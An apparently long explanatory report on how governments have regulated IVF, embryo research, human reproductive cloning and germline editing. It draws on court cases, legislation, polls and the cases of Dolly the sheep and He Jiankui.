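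Under the Nuffield proposal, researchers who wanted to grow embryos past 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for each project, and the regulator would enforce it as a condition of the licence. The longer period would let them watch the neural tube close, the step that goes wrong in spina bifida, and see organs begin to form. The council expects this to improve IVF and reduce miscarriages. Smajdor replies that scientists' similar promises about embryonic stem cells now seem exaggerated, and that scientists themselves have the most to gain.

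Warnock's defence of a fixed number would support a 30-day limit as well as a 14-day one. The twinning argument would not, because an embryo can no longer split into twins at 30 days. By then it also has a beating heart tube. Anyone who accepted the 14-day limit because no individual yet existed would need a new reason to accept the longer one. Only Parliament can change the limit, and it has not yet done so.

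### Costa Rica and Italy

Costa Rica banned IVF itself. A 1995 government decree had allowed it for married couples, but doctors could fertilise no more than six eggs at a time and had to transfer every embryo, so clinics had no spare embryos to freeze or discard. In March 2000 the constitutional chamber of the supreme court struck down the decree, holding that an embryo was a person with a right to life and that IVF exposed embryos to an unacceptable risk of death. Fifteen children had been born under the decree. After the ruling, couples who could afford it went abroad for treatment.

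Several couples took their case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which ruled against Costa Rica in November 2012. The American Convention on Human Rights protects life "in general, from the moment of conception". The court interpreted "conception" as the embryo's implantation in the womb, and held that the words "in general" allowed protection to increase as a pregnancy developed. Critics thought the convention's drafters had plainly meant fertilisation when they wrote it in 1969.

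Costa Rica took more than three years to comply. Bills stalled in its legislature, so in September 2015 President Luis Guillermo Solís legalised IVF by decree. The constitutional chamber annulled his decree, but in February 2016 the Inter-American Court ordered that it stay in force. The ban had lasted almost sixteen years. Because an international court ended it over domestic resistance, the ban's end is only weak evidence that Costa Ricans had stopped objecting.

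Italy allowed IVF but tightly restricted it in a law of February 2004. Opponents forced a referendum on parts of the law in June 2005. The Catholic bishops urged people not to vote, and turnout was only 26 per cent, well below the 50 per cent needed for a valid result. Infertile couples and carriers of genetic diseases then challenged the law in court, with considerable success.

| What the 2004 law forbade | What became of it |
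| --- | --- |
| Making more than three embryos at a time, or holding any back from transfer | The Constitutional Court struck this down in 2009 |
| Using donated eggs or sperm | The court struck this down in 2014 |
| IVF for fertile couples who carry a serious genetic disease | The court struck this down in 2015 |
| IVF for single women | Still in force; the court declined to overturn it in 2025 |
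| Research that destroys embryos | Still in force; the European Court of Human Rights rejected a challenge in 2015 |

Patients brought the cases that overturned the first three rules, and each could point to a treatment that the law denied them. The woman who challenged the research ban wanted to donate embryos she had decided not to use after her partner died. She lost no medical benefit when the court refused her. The ban on embryo research has now lasted more than twenty years, although judges have struck down most of the rest of the law. Patients with incurable diseases have an interest in such research, but they can seldom show a judge which cure the ban has denied them.

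### Alabama's nineteen days

In December 2020 a patient wandered into the storage room of a fertility clinic in Mobile, Alabama, picked up several frozen embryos and dropped them. The couples storing them sued under an 1872 law on the wrongful death of a child. On 16 February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that the law covered embryos outside the womb. Chief Justice Tom Parker added a separate opinion that drew on Genesis and warned of God's wrath.

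IVF remained legal after the ruling, but any clinic that lost or discarded an embryo now risked being sued for the death of a child. Several of the state's clinics stopped treatment within days, some when patients were about to have embryos transferred. On 6 March, 19 days after the ruling, the legislature passed a law giving people who provide or receive IVF immunity from lawsuits and prosecution over damaged or destroyed embryos. Prosecutors cannot charge the manufacturers of IVF supplies either, but patients can still sue those companies for up to the price of the affected treatment cycle. Governor Kay Ivey, who like most of the legislators was a Republican opposed to abortion, signed the law that night.

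The new law barred anyone from suing or prosecuting an IVF provider over the death of an embryo, but it left the court's view that an embryo is a child untouched. Taken literally, that is a startling position, but it let legislators protect a treatment their voters wanted without giving up a principle that many of those voters also held. One of the defendants, Mobile's main hospital, still decided to stop offering IVF at the end of 2024 because of the legal uncertainty.

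The plaintiffs were IVF patients who wanted the law to recognise their embryos as children because they had hoped to raise them. Their case shows that a person can give embryos a very high moral status and still choose IVF.

### Why believers still object

In June 2024 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution criticising how IVF treats embryos. The same month Republicans in the US Senate blocked a Democratic bill to create a national right to IVF, according to Baptist News Global. Yet neither the denomination nor the party has seriously tried to ban the treatment nationally.

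Tolerance does not explain this well. A woman who thought chloroform sinful could refuse it and leave others alone, but someone who believes that IVF kills children has a reason to stop everybody. *Donum Vitae* drew that conclusion and asked governments to forbid experiments on embryos and the donation of eggs and sperm. But many church members disagree. In 2024, 63 per cent of Americans who attend church weekly called IVF morally acceptable, the Illinois Baptist reported. A legislator who proposed a ban would be opposing many religious voters as well as nearly everyone else.

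It also helps that people can meet part of the objection without giving up IVF. Couples can ask a clinic to fertilise only as many eggs as they will use, or give their spare embryos to another couple. Louisiana has forbidden the intentional destruction of viable IVF embryos since 1986, and clinics there still treat patients, often sending embryos to other states for storage. Rules like this let legislators protect embryos without denying infertile voters treatment. They don't satisfy Catholics who reject all IVF because it separates procreation from sex, but few voters hold that view strictly.

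IVF is now so common that a ban is even less likely. Clinics in Europe carried out 960,347 treatment cycles in 2022, according to Remembryo's *Highlights from ESHRE’s 41st Annual Meeting (2025)* (2025), and about one in forty American babies is now conceived this way. Many churchgoers have a child conceived by IVF in their family or congregation.

Some witnesses in 1979 had hoped that freezing would save the spare embryos, but it has left hundreds of thousands of them in storage. In its 2008 instruction, *Dignitas Personae*, the Vatican's doctrinal office rejected using them for research or to treat disease, or giving them to infertile couples. It had doubts even about women's offers to carry them simply to save their lives, and concluded that the injustice could not be put right.

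## Human reproductive cloning: bans that have held for over twenty years

Reproductive cloning means making a child who is a genetic copy of another person, living or dead. IVF clinics already do most of what this would require, since they collect eggs, grow embryos and transfer them to a womb. Yet many governments banned reproductive cloning before anyone had done it, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has done it since.

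### How cloning works and how often it fails

Nearly every cell in the body contains a full set of genes, but a skin cell uses only the ones it needs. The method that produced Dolly, called somatic cell nuclear transfer, puts a body cell's nucleus into an emptied egg, and a pulse of electricity starts the egg dividing. The egg then has to reset the body cell's genes so that they work as they would in an embryo. The reset is often incomplete, and the new cells still behave partly like skin or udder cells.

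Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, made 277 cloned embryos to get one lamb. Nine in ten of the embryos stopped growing before the team could transfer them to a ewe. The method remained inefficient in other animals. The New Atlantis, an American journal that wants all human cloning banned, reported in *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* that only 1 to 3 per cent of transferred animal embryos were leading to live births in 2010. Scientists have now cloned at least 25 species, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2025).

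Monkeys, the closest test for human cloning, were among the hardest animals to clone. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs without producing a baby. The table compares Dolly with the main attempts to clone macaques.

| Reported | Animal | Embryos transferred | Live births |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | Sheep (Dolly), from adult cells | 29 | 1 |
| 2010 | Rhesus macaque, Mitalipov's team | 67 | 0 |
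| 2018 | Crab-eating macaque, from fetal cells | 79 | 2 |
| 2018 | Crab-eating macaque, from adult cells | 181 | 2, both of which soon died |
| 2019 | Crab-eating macaque, from a gene-edited monkey | 325 | 5 |
| 2024 | Rhesus macaque, with a replaced placenta | 11 | 1 |

Chinese teams produced all the monkeys that were born. The 2018 attempt with adult cells is the most relevant to people, because copying a living adult would require adult cells. The monkey reported in 2024 was still alive after more than two years. To make it, researchers replaced the cloned embryo's outer layer, which forms the placenta, with one from an ordinary IVF embryo. One birth from eleven embryos is too little evidence to establish a success rate, but it supports the idea that a faulty placenta causes many of the failures.

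Cloned animals that survive to birth are often ill. In studies of cloned cattle, the share with defects ranged from zero to 100 per cent, with a median of 44 per cent. In mice and pigs it was usually 10 per cent or less. Early fears that clones would age prematurely have less support. Dolly died at six, but four sheep cloned from the same cells were ageing normally at seven to nine.

Researchers did not clone human embryos until 2013. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk had claimed to have done so in 2004 and 2005, but he had faked the results. Mitalipov succeeded partly by adding caffeine to the fluid in which his embryos grew. About one in five survived to the blastocyst stage, five or six days into development, compared with about half of IVF embryos. He wanted to make stem cells and did not try to start a pregnancy.

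### The objections and the replies

Kass's main arguments against cloning would apply even if every clone were healthy. He thought a cloned child would live in the shadow of a life someone else had already lived. Parents would choose a genome because they knew something about the person who had it, and would watch the child for the same talents or failings. Cloning would also confuse kinship, since a woman who gave birth to her own clone would be her daughter's twin. His broadest complaint was that cloning turns procreation into manufacture, because a cloner selects the child's whole genome in advance, which two people who conceive a child do not do.

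Defenders usually answer the worry about identity by pointing to identical twins, who share a genome but are different people. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely, who sees no good reason to clone anyone, makes the same point in Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*. The comparison shows that a clone would be a separate person, but it does not address the worry about expectations, because twins grow up together and neither has a finished life for the other to match. The historian Daniel Kevles, who thought society would come to accept cloning, conceded in MIT Technology Review in June 2002 that nobody had ever been raised by their own identical twin, and that how such a child would turn out was "anybody's guess".

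In response to the kinship objection, defenders of cloning can point to sperm donors, surrogates and step-parents. Many children already grow up with people who are not their genetic parents, and most do well. Evidence could show whether a clone would do as well, but nobody can collect it without making some clones.

The manufacture objection depends partly on why somebody wants a clone. Parents who copied a chess champion would be choosing a child's traits, but a man who produces no sperm may want a clone of himself only to have a child who is genetically his, as fertile men can. Kevles reported that infertile, gay and lesbian couples were asking for cloning for this reason. James Grifo, a fertility specialist in New York, said that none of cloning's opponents had "seen the misery my patients are living through".

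Other defenders suggested medical uses. If two people each carry one faulty copy of the gene for Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal disorder of the nervous system, each child they conceive has a one-in-four chance of having the disease. A clone of either parent would be a healthy carrier. But the couple can already avoid having a child with the disease by using a donor or by having a clinic test their IVF embryos.

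Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, reports that most writers on both sides accepted the objection about physical harm and thought the animal results made it unethical to attempt human cloning. Ramsey had made a similar objection to IVF, but Edwards was confident in IVF because of his animal work, whereas cloned animals kept dying. The biologist Rudolf Jaenisch, who supported research cloning, told MIT Technology Review that the defects in clones were a fundamental biological problem, unlike the technical hurdles of early IVF.

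In the more successful of the 2018 macaque experiments, the Chinese team used 21 surrogate mothers to get two babies, and four of the six pregnancies failed. If human cloning succeeded at the same rate, someone who wanted a single cloned child would have to find about ten women willing to be surrogates.

### A European ban and an American proposal for a pause

People who disagreed about Kass's arguments could support the same law because they agreed about the danger, but their reasons still affected how they wanted to write it. The commission that advised President Clinton in 1997 effectively proposed a moratorium. It wanted Congress to forbid anyone to create a child by cloning, but to let the law expire after three to five years unless renewed. It also asked for public debate to continue, so that the country could settle a long-term policy if the safety problems were ever solved.

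The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, chose a permanent ban. Its *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), signed in Paris that January, prohibits any attempt to create a person "genetically identical to another human being, whether living or dead". It gives human dignity as the main reason and medical and psychological problems as an additional one. Governments may not make exceptions to the protocol, but they can leave it on about three months' notice.

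The protocol came into force in March 2001. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 24 countries that had ratified it by November 2025 and nine that had signed but not ratified, including France and Italy. Britain and Germany never signed, but both prohibit reproductive cloning in their own law. Germany has done so since 1990, six years before Dolly was born.

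Britain's ban came about through a lawsuit by opponents of cloning. The fertility regulator had said that cloning needed a licence and that it would not grant one for treatment. But the 1990 Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, and cloned embryos are created without it. *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* describes how the Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed all destructive use of embryos, asked the High Court to declare that cloned embryos fell outside the Act. In November 2001 the court agreed, which left reproductive cloning unregulated. Less than three weeks later Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman any embryo not created by fertilisation.

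Higher courts later reversed the judgment, but Parliament kept the ban and in 2008 moved it into the main legislation on fertility treatment. The case shows the danger of tying a ban to one technique. Langlois notes that most national laws mention only nuclear transfer and may not cover newer methods. Canada's 2004 law instead defines a clone by its genes, whatever technique produced it.

In Australia, legislators gave way much more easily on research cloning than on reproductive cloning. A 2002 law banned both, according to *Variations and voids*. After a public review, Parliament legalised research cloning under licence in 2006 but kept the ban on cloning to make a child. In 2025, Queensland replaced the regulation that accompanies its own ban with one that runs until 2035 (Queensland Government, *Research Involving Human Embryos and Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Regulation*,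 2025).

### The United Nations declaration

In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. Hardly any government wanted to defend the practice, but Costa Rica, the United States and dozens of other countries wanted the treaty to forbid research cloning too. They feared that a narrower treaty would imply that making and destroying embryos was acceptable. Britain, China, Japan and Belgium were among those that wanted the treaty to cover only reproductive cloning.

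The Scientist's *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* reports that 63 science academies also called for a treaty that would ban making cloned children worldwide but leave research cloning legal.

In November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Islamic states, proposed postponing the debate for two years, and a UN committee agreed by 80 votes to 79. Neither side's draft came to a vote, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. In December the General Assembly cut the delay to one year, and the committee debated a treaty again in October and November 2004. The two sides still could not agree, so in December the Assembly decided to prepare a non-binding declaration instead, which it adopted on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch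 as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that sees no such conflict in research cloning can read this wording as allowing it.

The 34 votes against the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning are little evidence of support for cloning children, since Britain, Japan, Belgium and France all voted no and all ban it. France and Germany, which had together proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, voted on opposite sides.

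UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, tried again in 2008, when its working group recommended a binding convention. The group decided in 2009 that further discussion would be enough, then went back to recommending a convention in 2010. Member states remained divided, and UNESCO dropped the proposal in 2011. The outgoing chair of its bioethics committee thought the countries would never agree, because they were really arguing about the status of the embryo. UNESCO's advisers called for a ban again in 2015, but no treaty followed.

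### How many countries ban it

Roughly fifty countries ban reproductive cloning, but no recent authoritative count exists. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* gives about 46, less than a quarter of the world's countries. A 2007 UN University study, summarised in BioEdge's *UN group calls for ban on cloned babies*, counted 50 countries with a ban and about 140 without one.

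The totals differ partly because governments use different kinds of rules. Masci (2017), of the Pew Research Center, listed China among the countries with no legal prohibition, though ministerial regulations already forbade the practice. A 2021 amendment to China's criminal code made it a crime to implant a cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.

Germany, Denmark, Japan, Australia, the Netherlands, Belgium and Canada all banned reproductive cloning before December 2006, so their bans meet the twenty-year test for a lasting ban. No legislature appears to have repealed such a ban, and nobody has produced evidence of a cloned child.

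### Why the United States has no federal law

Members of both parties in Congress wanted to ban reproductive cloning, but they disagreed about whether to ban research cloning too. The first bill appeared in March 1997, days after the news about Dolly. In 1998 the Democratic senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ten-year ban on placing a cloned embryo in a womb, with a fine of $1 million, that would have left research cloning legal. Opponents of abortion called bills like hers "clone-and-kill" laws, because scientists could make cloned embryos but would then have to freeze or destroy them.

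The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* reports that the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 in July 2001 to ban cloning for both reproduction and research. The House passed the bill again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected, by 204 votes to 213, a Democratic bill that would have banned only reproductive cloning. Each side preferred no law to one that went against its position on cloning embryos for research.

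The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, filled part of the gap. In a 1998 letter, it told the boards that review medical research that existing law gave it authority over cloning. Anyone who wanted to create a child by cloning needed its permission, which it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. It later stopped work at a West Virginia laboratory run by Clonaid, a company founded by the Raëlians, a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity.

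The FDA's position is weaker than a statute in two ways. A cloned embryo may not count as a medical product, and no court has ruled on the question. The agency also based its refusal on safety grounds, so a safe method would remove its stated reason. By about 2015, seven states prohibited all human cloning and ten prohibited only reproductive cloning, while more than half the states had no law on the subject.

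### Thirty years of disapproval

Most Americans have disapproved of human cloning since the announcement of Dolly the sheep in 1997. Gallup reported that 88 per cent told pollsters after the announcement that cloning humans would be morally wrong. In a Time/CNN poll in February 2001, opponents most often gave religious belief as their reason, which suggests that evidence of safety would not have satisfied many of them.

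Gallup has asked about cloning humans almost every year since 2001. In May 2001, 7 per cent called it morally acceptable and 88 per cent called it wrong. Acceptance rose slowly to a peak of 16 per cent in 2018, then fell to 8 per cent in 2025 and 9 per cent in May 2026, when 86 per cent called it wrong. Differences of a point or two could be sampling error in polls of this size, but the fall since 2018 is probably real.

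Cloning humans and extramarital affairs have usually been the least accepted of the behaviours Gallup tracks. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, published in 2026, found similarly low support for cloning humans among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Yet 59 per cent of respondents accepted medical research on stem cells from human embryos. Familiarity has not made animal cloning more accepted. Only 27 per cent called it acceptable in 2026, the lowest figure in the series, after three decades of cloned sheep, cattle and pets.

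A comparison with the 82 per cent who accept IVF is not quite fair, because people can see that IVF has produced millions of healthy children. In 1969, before any had been born, most Americans objected to IVF too. No healthy cloned baby has been born, so the polls cannot show whether the objection to cloning, which has lasted for thirty years, would continue if one were.

### A forecast that has not come true

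Kevles expected people to accept cloning as they had accepted IVF. In his 2002 article he wrote that "human cloning will almost surely happen", although 24 countries had already banned it. He recalled that critics had denounced artificial insemination, IVF and surrogacy, but people accepted all three once these techniques met a need. If cloning became reliably safe, he argued, demand would probably overcome any remaining moral objection.

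More than 24 years later, there is no credible report of a cloned child. Kevles gave no date, so his forecast could still come true, but his account of how it would happen has held up poorly. He expected research cloning to spread through laboratories and lead to cloned babies sooner. Instead, most scientists found an easier source of stem cells. He also thought *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that protected abortion, might protect cloning from a federal ban, but the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in 2022. He noted that 6 to 7 per cent of American adults supported human cloning, and support is now only slightly higher.

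The UN University study made a similar mistake in 2007 when it called reproductive cloning inevitable and urged governments to protect the rights of cloned children.

Kevles reasoned from techniques that had worked and that many patients wanted. A list of accepted reproductive technologies leaves out any that were too dangerous or that few people wanted, so it makes acceptance look more certain than it is. His claim about what would happen if cloning became safe is still untested, because cloning has never become safe.

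### Why nobody has done it

The law cannot be the whole explanation, because many countries never banned cloning and nobody seems to have tried it there either (Greely 2020, *Human reproductive cloning*). Bans may still deter scientists with the necessary skills, most of whom work in countries with strict rules. Greely suggests that when a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to prison in 2019 for creating gene-edited babies, it may have frightened other scientists.

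For the first sixteen years after Dolly's announcement, the simplest reason the bans held was that nobody could clone a human. Several people said they would. The physicist Richard Seed announced a plan and seems to have done nothing. The fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos promised a clone within two years and claimed pregnancies, but no births. Clonaid announced a baby called Eve in December 2002 and claimed 14 clones by 2004, but did not let anyone test them. None of these people accepted the moral objection or was deterred by the threat of harm to children, but even the most experienced laboratories in the world could not yet keep a cloned human embryo alive for a week.

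That obstacle disappeared in 2013, and the announcements did not resume. The danger to the child is part of the reason. A doctor who copied the Chinese monkey experiments would have to recruit many women for pregnancies that would mostly fail, and could expect prosecution or ruin if a baby was born with severe defects. Refractor's *30 years since Dolly the sheep*, published in July 2026, still gives safety as the main barrier. But early heart transplants also killed most patients, and surgeons kept trying until the results forced them to stop. Their patients were already dying, whereas no one needs a clone to survive.

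Demand for human cloning is weak mainly because infertile people have better choices. IVF works for many couples, and clinics can often help a man with very few sperm by injecting one directly into an egg. Donated eggs or sperm let other couples have a child who is genetically related to one of them. Cloning would help only people who cannot use their own eggs or sperm but still insist on a genetic child, and people who want to copy a particular person. The pet trade suggests that few people will pay for a copy even when it is legal. An early American company, Genetic Savings & Clone, failed, and the firms that now clone dogs and horses have a small market. Pets are an imperfect guide, since people may want a genetic child far more than a copy of their dog.

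Scientists' opposition also mattered because very few people have the skills to clone a primate. Wilmut called human cloning "offensive". In 2002 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended a legal ban on cloning babies, after concluding that it was dangerous and likely to fail. Many researchers opposed cloning babies out of conviction, but also because condemning it let them defend research cloning, which they wanted to continue. IVF was different because Edwards and Steptoe were trying to produce a baby and had patients asking them to succeed.

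Research cloning then lost much of its purpose. In 2006 the scientist Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into cells resembling embryonic stem cells by adding a few genes, and a year later he and James Thomson did the same with human cells. The main reason to clone human embryos had been the hope of growing tissue that a patient's immune system would accept, and reprogrammed cells offered the same prospect without eggs or embryos. Fewer laboratories therefore had a reason to improve the steps that reproductive cloning would also need. Most of the laws against cloning came earlier, so this cannot explain the bans, but it helps explain why the technique for humans has advanced so little.

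Greely wondered in 2020 why no vain billionaire had tried to clone himself. In July 2026 the American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, who is trying to avoid ageing, announced that he had cloned himself "as a newborn". *Bryan Johnson Says He’s Cloned Himself “As a Newborn”* (Landymore, 2026) explains that he had only had some of his adult cells reprogrammed into stem cells.

The danger of cloning and the lack of demand for it probably did more than the moral objection to keep the bans unbroken. The evidence cannot fully separate these causes, because moral disapproval also discourages the research that might make cloning safer. The bans have not yet been tested by a safe method. That test would require scientists to be able to clone monkeys from adult cells about as reliably as clinics now produce babies by IVF, and infertile patients to be willing to campaign for the right to use the technique.

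## Germline editing: a prohibition under pressure

Bans on human cloning have never faced much demand because nobody has found a safe way to clone a person. The ban on germline editing, which changes DNA that later generations inherit, may soon face such demand. Governments prohibited germline editing decades before anyone could do it. A Chinese scientist edited the germline in 2018, and founders of several American companies now want to develop the technique for parents.

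### Editing a patient and editing an embryo

CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing tool, consists of a protein that cuts DNA and a guide molecule that leads it to a chosen place. The cell repairs the cut, and scientists try to steer the repair so that it disables or corrects a gene. In a sickle cell treatment that the FDA approved in 2023, doctors remove a patient's blood-forming cells, edit them with CRISPR and put them back. An editing error could harm the patient but would almost certainly not pass to the patient's children.

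KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* (July 2026) points out that patients treated with gene therapy can still pass on the mutation that made them ill. An edit made at fertilisation could reach every cell, including those that later become eggs or sperm. It might also cost much less. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports an estimate of as little as a few thousand dollars from Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded an embryo-editing company. Gene therapies for living patients routinely cost millions.

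The result is hard to check, however. Clinics can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing, and CRISPR often edits some cells and misses others, producing a mosaic embryo. A few correct cells therefore do not show that the rest are correct. In 2020 a commission of the US national academies and Britain's Royal Society found it "difficult to envision" a method that could check every cell before pregnancy.

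Few couples need embryo editing to avoid passing on a disease. Most can use IVF and have the clinic select an embryo without the mutation. This fails when every embryo will inherit the disease, for example when both parents have sickle cell disease. According to Undark, a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that such couples have fewer than a dozen babies a year in the United States. The 2020 commission thought there might be 200 couples in India certain to pass on beta thalassaemia, another blood disorder, and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa certain to pass on sickle cell mutations. These numbers could grow as better treatment lets more people with such diseases live long enough to have children together.

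### Four objections and the replies

One objection is that mistakes would pass to descendants. A harmful edit might cause illness only in later life, and it would be difficult to remove once it had spread through a family. Defenders reply that every child is already born with dozens of mutations that neither parent had. This is a fair reply to worries about a single stray change, but CRISPR can also destroy a whole chromosome. Evidence could resolve most of this objection, though evidence about grandchildren would take half a century to collect.

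Another objection is that descendants cannot consent, though nobody consents to the genes they are born with, and parents make other irreversible decisions for their children. The objection is stronger when the child would have been healthy anyway, because the child then bears a risk for something the parents wanted. Editing an embryo also differs somewhat from treating a sick child. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics argued in 2018 that an embryo in the laboratory "is not an actual person but a possible person". The parents could have a child in another way or have none, so the council compared embryo editing to infertility treatment.

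The fear of eugenics has had the most influence on international bodies. In 2015 a UNESCO panel warned that inherited changes could threaten people's equal dignity and "renew eugenics" (Genetic Literacy Project, *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing*, 2015). The usual reply is that governments in the twentieth century sterilised people by force, whereas parents would be making a free choice. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, doubts that the choice would stay free. He told Undark that a parent who had suffered racial discrimination might find changing a child's skin colour abhorrent but also "parentally responsible, even obligatory". Parents could feel this pressure without any official forcing them. The objection is partly a prediction, and testing it would require allowing the practice on a large scale.

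UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome also calls the genome, "in a symbolic sense", the heritage of humanity. On this view, no couple or doctor has the right to alter something that belongs to everyone. *Towards a Global Germline Ethics?* (2021), a chapter in a handbook on research regulation, replies that giving an embryo a gene variant that other people already carry does not change the shared stock of genes. It adds that nobody stops people from exposing their eggs or sperm to radiation before having children. The first argument works for corrections that restore a common version of a gene, but it does not cover new variants, which an imprecise edit can easily create.

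### Refusals from before the technology worked

The United States, Germany and the Council of Europe refused germline changes before 2000, when nobody had to give anything up as a result. The table adds the European convention to the American and German refusals that Cook-Deegan compared, and shows what happened to each.

| Rule | What it refuses | Who can change it | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
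| US gene-therapy committee's guidance, 1985 | Considering any proposal to alter the germline "at present" | The committee and its parent agency, by announcement | It stood for more than thirty years; the committee stopped reviewing gene-therapy trials in 2019 |
| Germany's Embryo Protection Act, 1990 | Altering a human germline cell that could be used for fertilisation, with up to five years in prison | Parliament | Still in force |
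| European convention on biomedicine, 1997 | Any intervention that aims to change the genome of descendants | The member states together, though any one can leave | Still in force |

The German law is the strictest of these, but the government that drafted it justified it mainly by the risks. In its memorandum to parliament, the government argued that scientists could not develop the technique without experimenting on people, and that the failures would be irreversible. In 2019 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government, concluded that the human germline is not inviolable in principle, but the criminal ban remains in force.

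Fear of eugenics lay behind the European convention, whose official commentary describes the ultimate fear as the deliberate production of people with chosen characteristics. Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022) reports that a Council of Europe committee re-examined the rule in 2022 and kept it, and counts 29 countries bound by the convention. Germany and Britain never joined, Germany because it thought the convention protected some research subjects too weakly, and Britain because it thought the convention too strict about embryo research.

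The German and European rules have lasted well over twenty years, but for most of that time nobody could have broken them. Chinese scientists first reported editing human embryos in April 2015, and those embryos could not have developed into babies.

### The American budget rider

Congress responded within months. In December 2015 it added a clause, often called the Aderholt Amendment, to the law that funds the FDA. Robert Aderholt, a Republican congressman from Alabama, had proposed the clause.

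Someone who wants to test a new treatment on people applies to the FDA, and may normally start 30 days after the agency receives the application unless it objects. If Congress had only forbidden the FDA to read applications for embryo editing, a trial could have gone ahead by default. The current text, in the US Congress's *119th Congress Public Law 37*, prevents this. It bars the agency from spending money even to acknowledge an application for research on embryos with heritable changes, and it treats any such application as "not received", so the 30 days never begin.

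The rider does not make embryo editing a crime or restrict privately funded laboratory work. Like the FDA's refusal to allow cloning, it relies on an untested claim that the agency has authority over embryos.

Like the Dickey-Wicker Amendment on embryo research, the rider lapses each year unless Congress renews it. In 2019 Sanford Bishop, the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee that writes the bill, left it out. Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, complained that the rider blocked every application regardless of merit, but both accepted its return within weeks. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019), Bishop had come to see it as a safeguard until other committees could consider the subject properly. Congress has not passed a permanent law in the seven years since.

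On 4 June 2026 the House passed a funding bill for 2027 that keeps the rider. The rider repeats a restriction that is more than ten years old, though *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) suggested that it might be a step towards tighter limits. Congress had not finished the 2027 bills by September, so it passed a stopgap law that continues the 2026 funding "under the authority and conditions" already attached to it. This keeps the rider in force until the stopgap runs out on 11 December 2026, and any further stopgap on the same terms would extend it again.

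The stopgap passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Legislators were voting to keep the government open, so the totals aren't evidence of their views on embryo editing. A legislator who wants to end the rider has to persuade colleagues to fight over the issue during a budget negotiation, while its supporters only have to leave the text alone.

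### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, because people who inherit a particular damaged version from both parents are highly resistant to the virus.

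The experiment offered the girls very little benefit. Clinics can remove HIV from a man's semen before IVF, so the twins were not at risk of infection from their father. He's own data showed that the edits had not reproduced the natural variant. They had produced versions of CCR5 that nobody had studied in people, and one twin still had a working copy of the gene. He had exposed the twins to the risks of embryo editing without reliably giving them the protection he promised.

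On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court found that they had forged ethics approvals, and disclosed a third edited child.

He Jiankui was charged with practising medicine without a licence. China had no criminal law against editing an embryo and starting a pregnancy with it, only ministerial rules from 2003. The bioethicists quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Chinese Bioethicists* noted that the court also blamed He for breaking regulations and ethical norms that carried no criminal or civil liability. They suspected that the judges were trying to fill a gap in the law, and praised them for it.

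The legislature filled the gap with the 2021 amendment, which made it a crime to implant a cloned human embryo and applies the same penalties to edited embryos. A 2024 ethics guideline describes any clinical research on germline editing as "irresponsible and not permitted", according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'* (2024). The State Council of China (2025) then issued a general regulation on clinical research with new biomedical technologies, which took effect on 1 May 2026.

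He left prison in 2022 and still works on gene editing without government support, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025). In January 2026 he told The New York Times that the three children were healthy, but the newspaper reported that no independent doctor had examined them (Zimmer, 2026). The only experiment of this kind has therefore produced almost no evidence about safety.

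The existing rules did not stop He Jiankui, but the reaction to his announcement gave other scientists a strong reason not to follow him. There has been no credible report of another baby from an edited embryo in the eight years since.

### A pause or a ban?

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on using germline editing to make children. They included two of the inventors of CRISPR editing, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. They proposed that no country allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the plan internationally for about two years, judged the use justified and had broad agreement among its people. The moratorium would not cover laboratory research or the treatment of patients' body cells.

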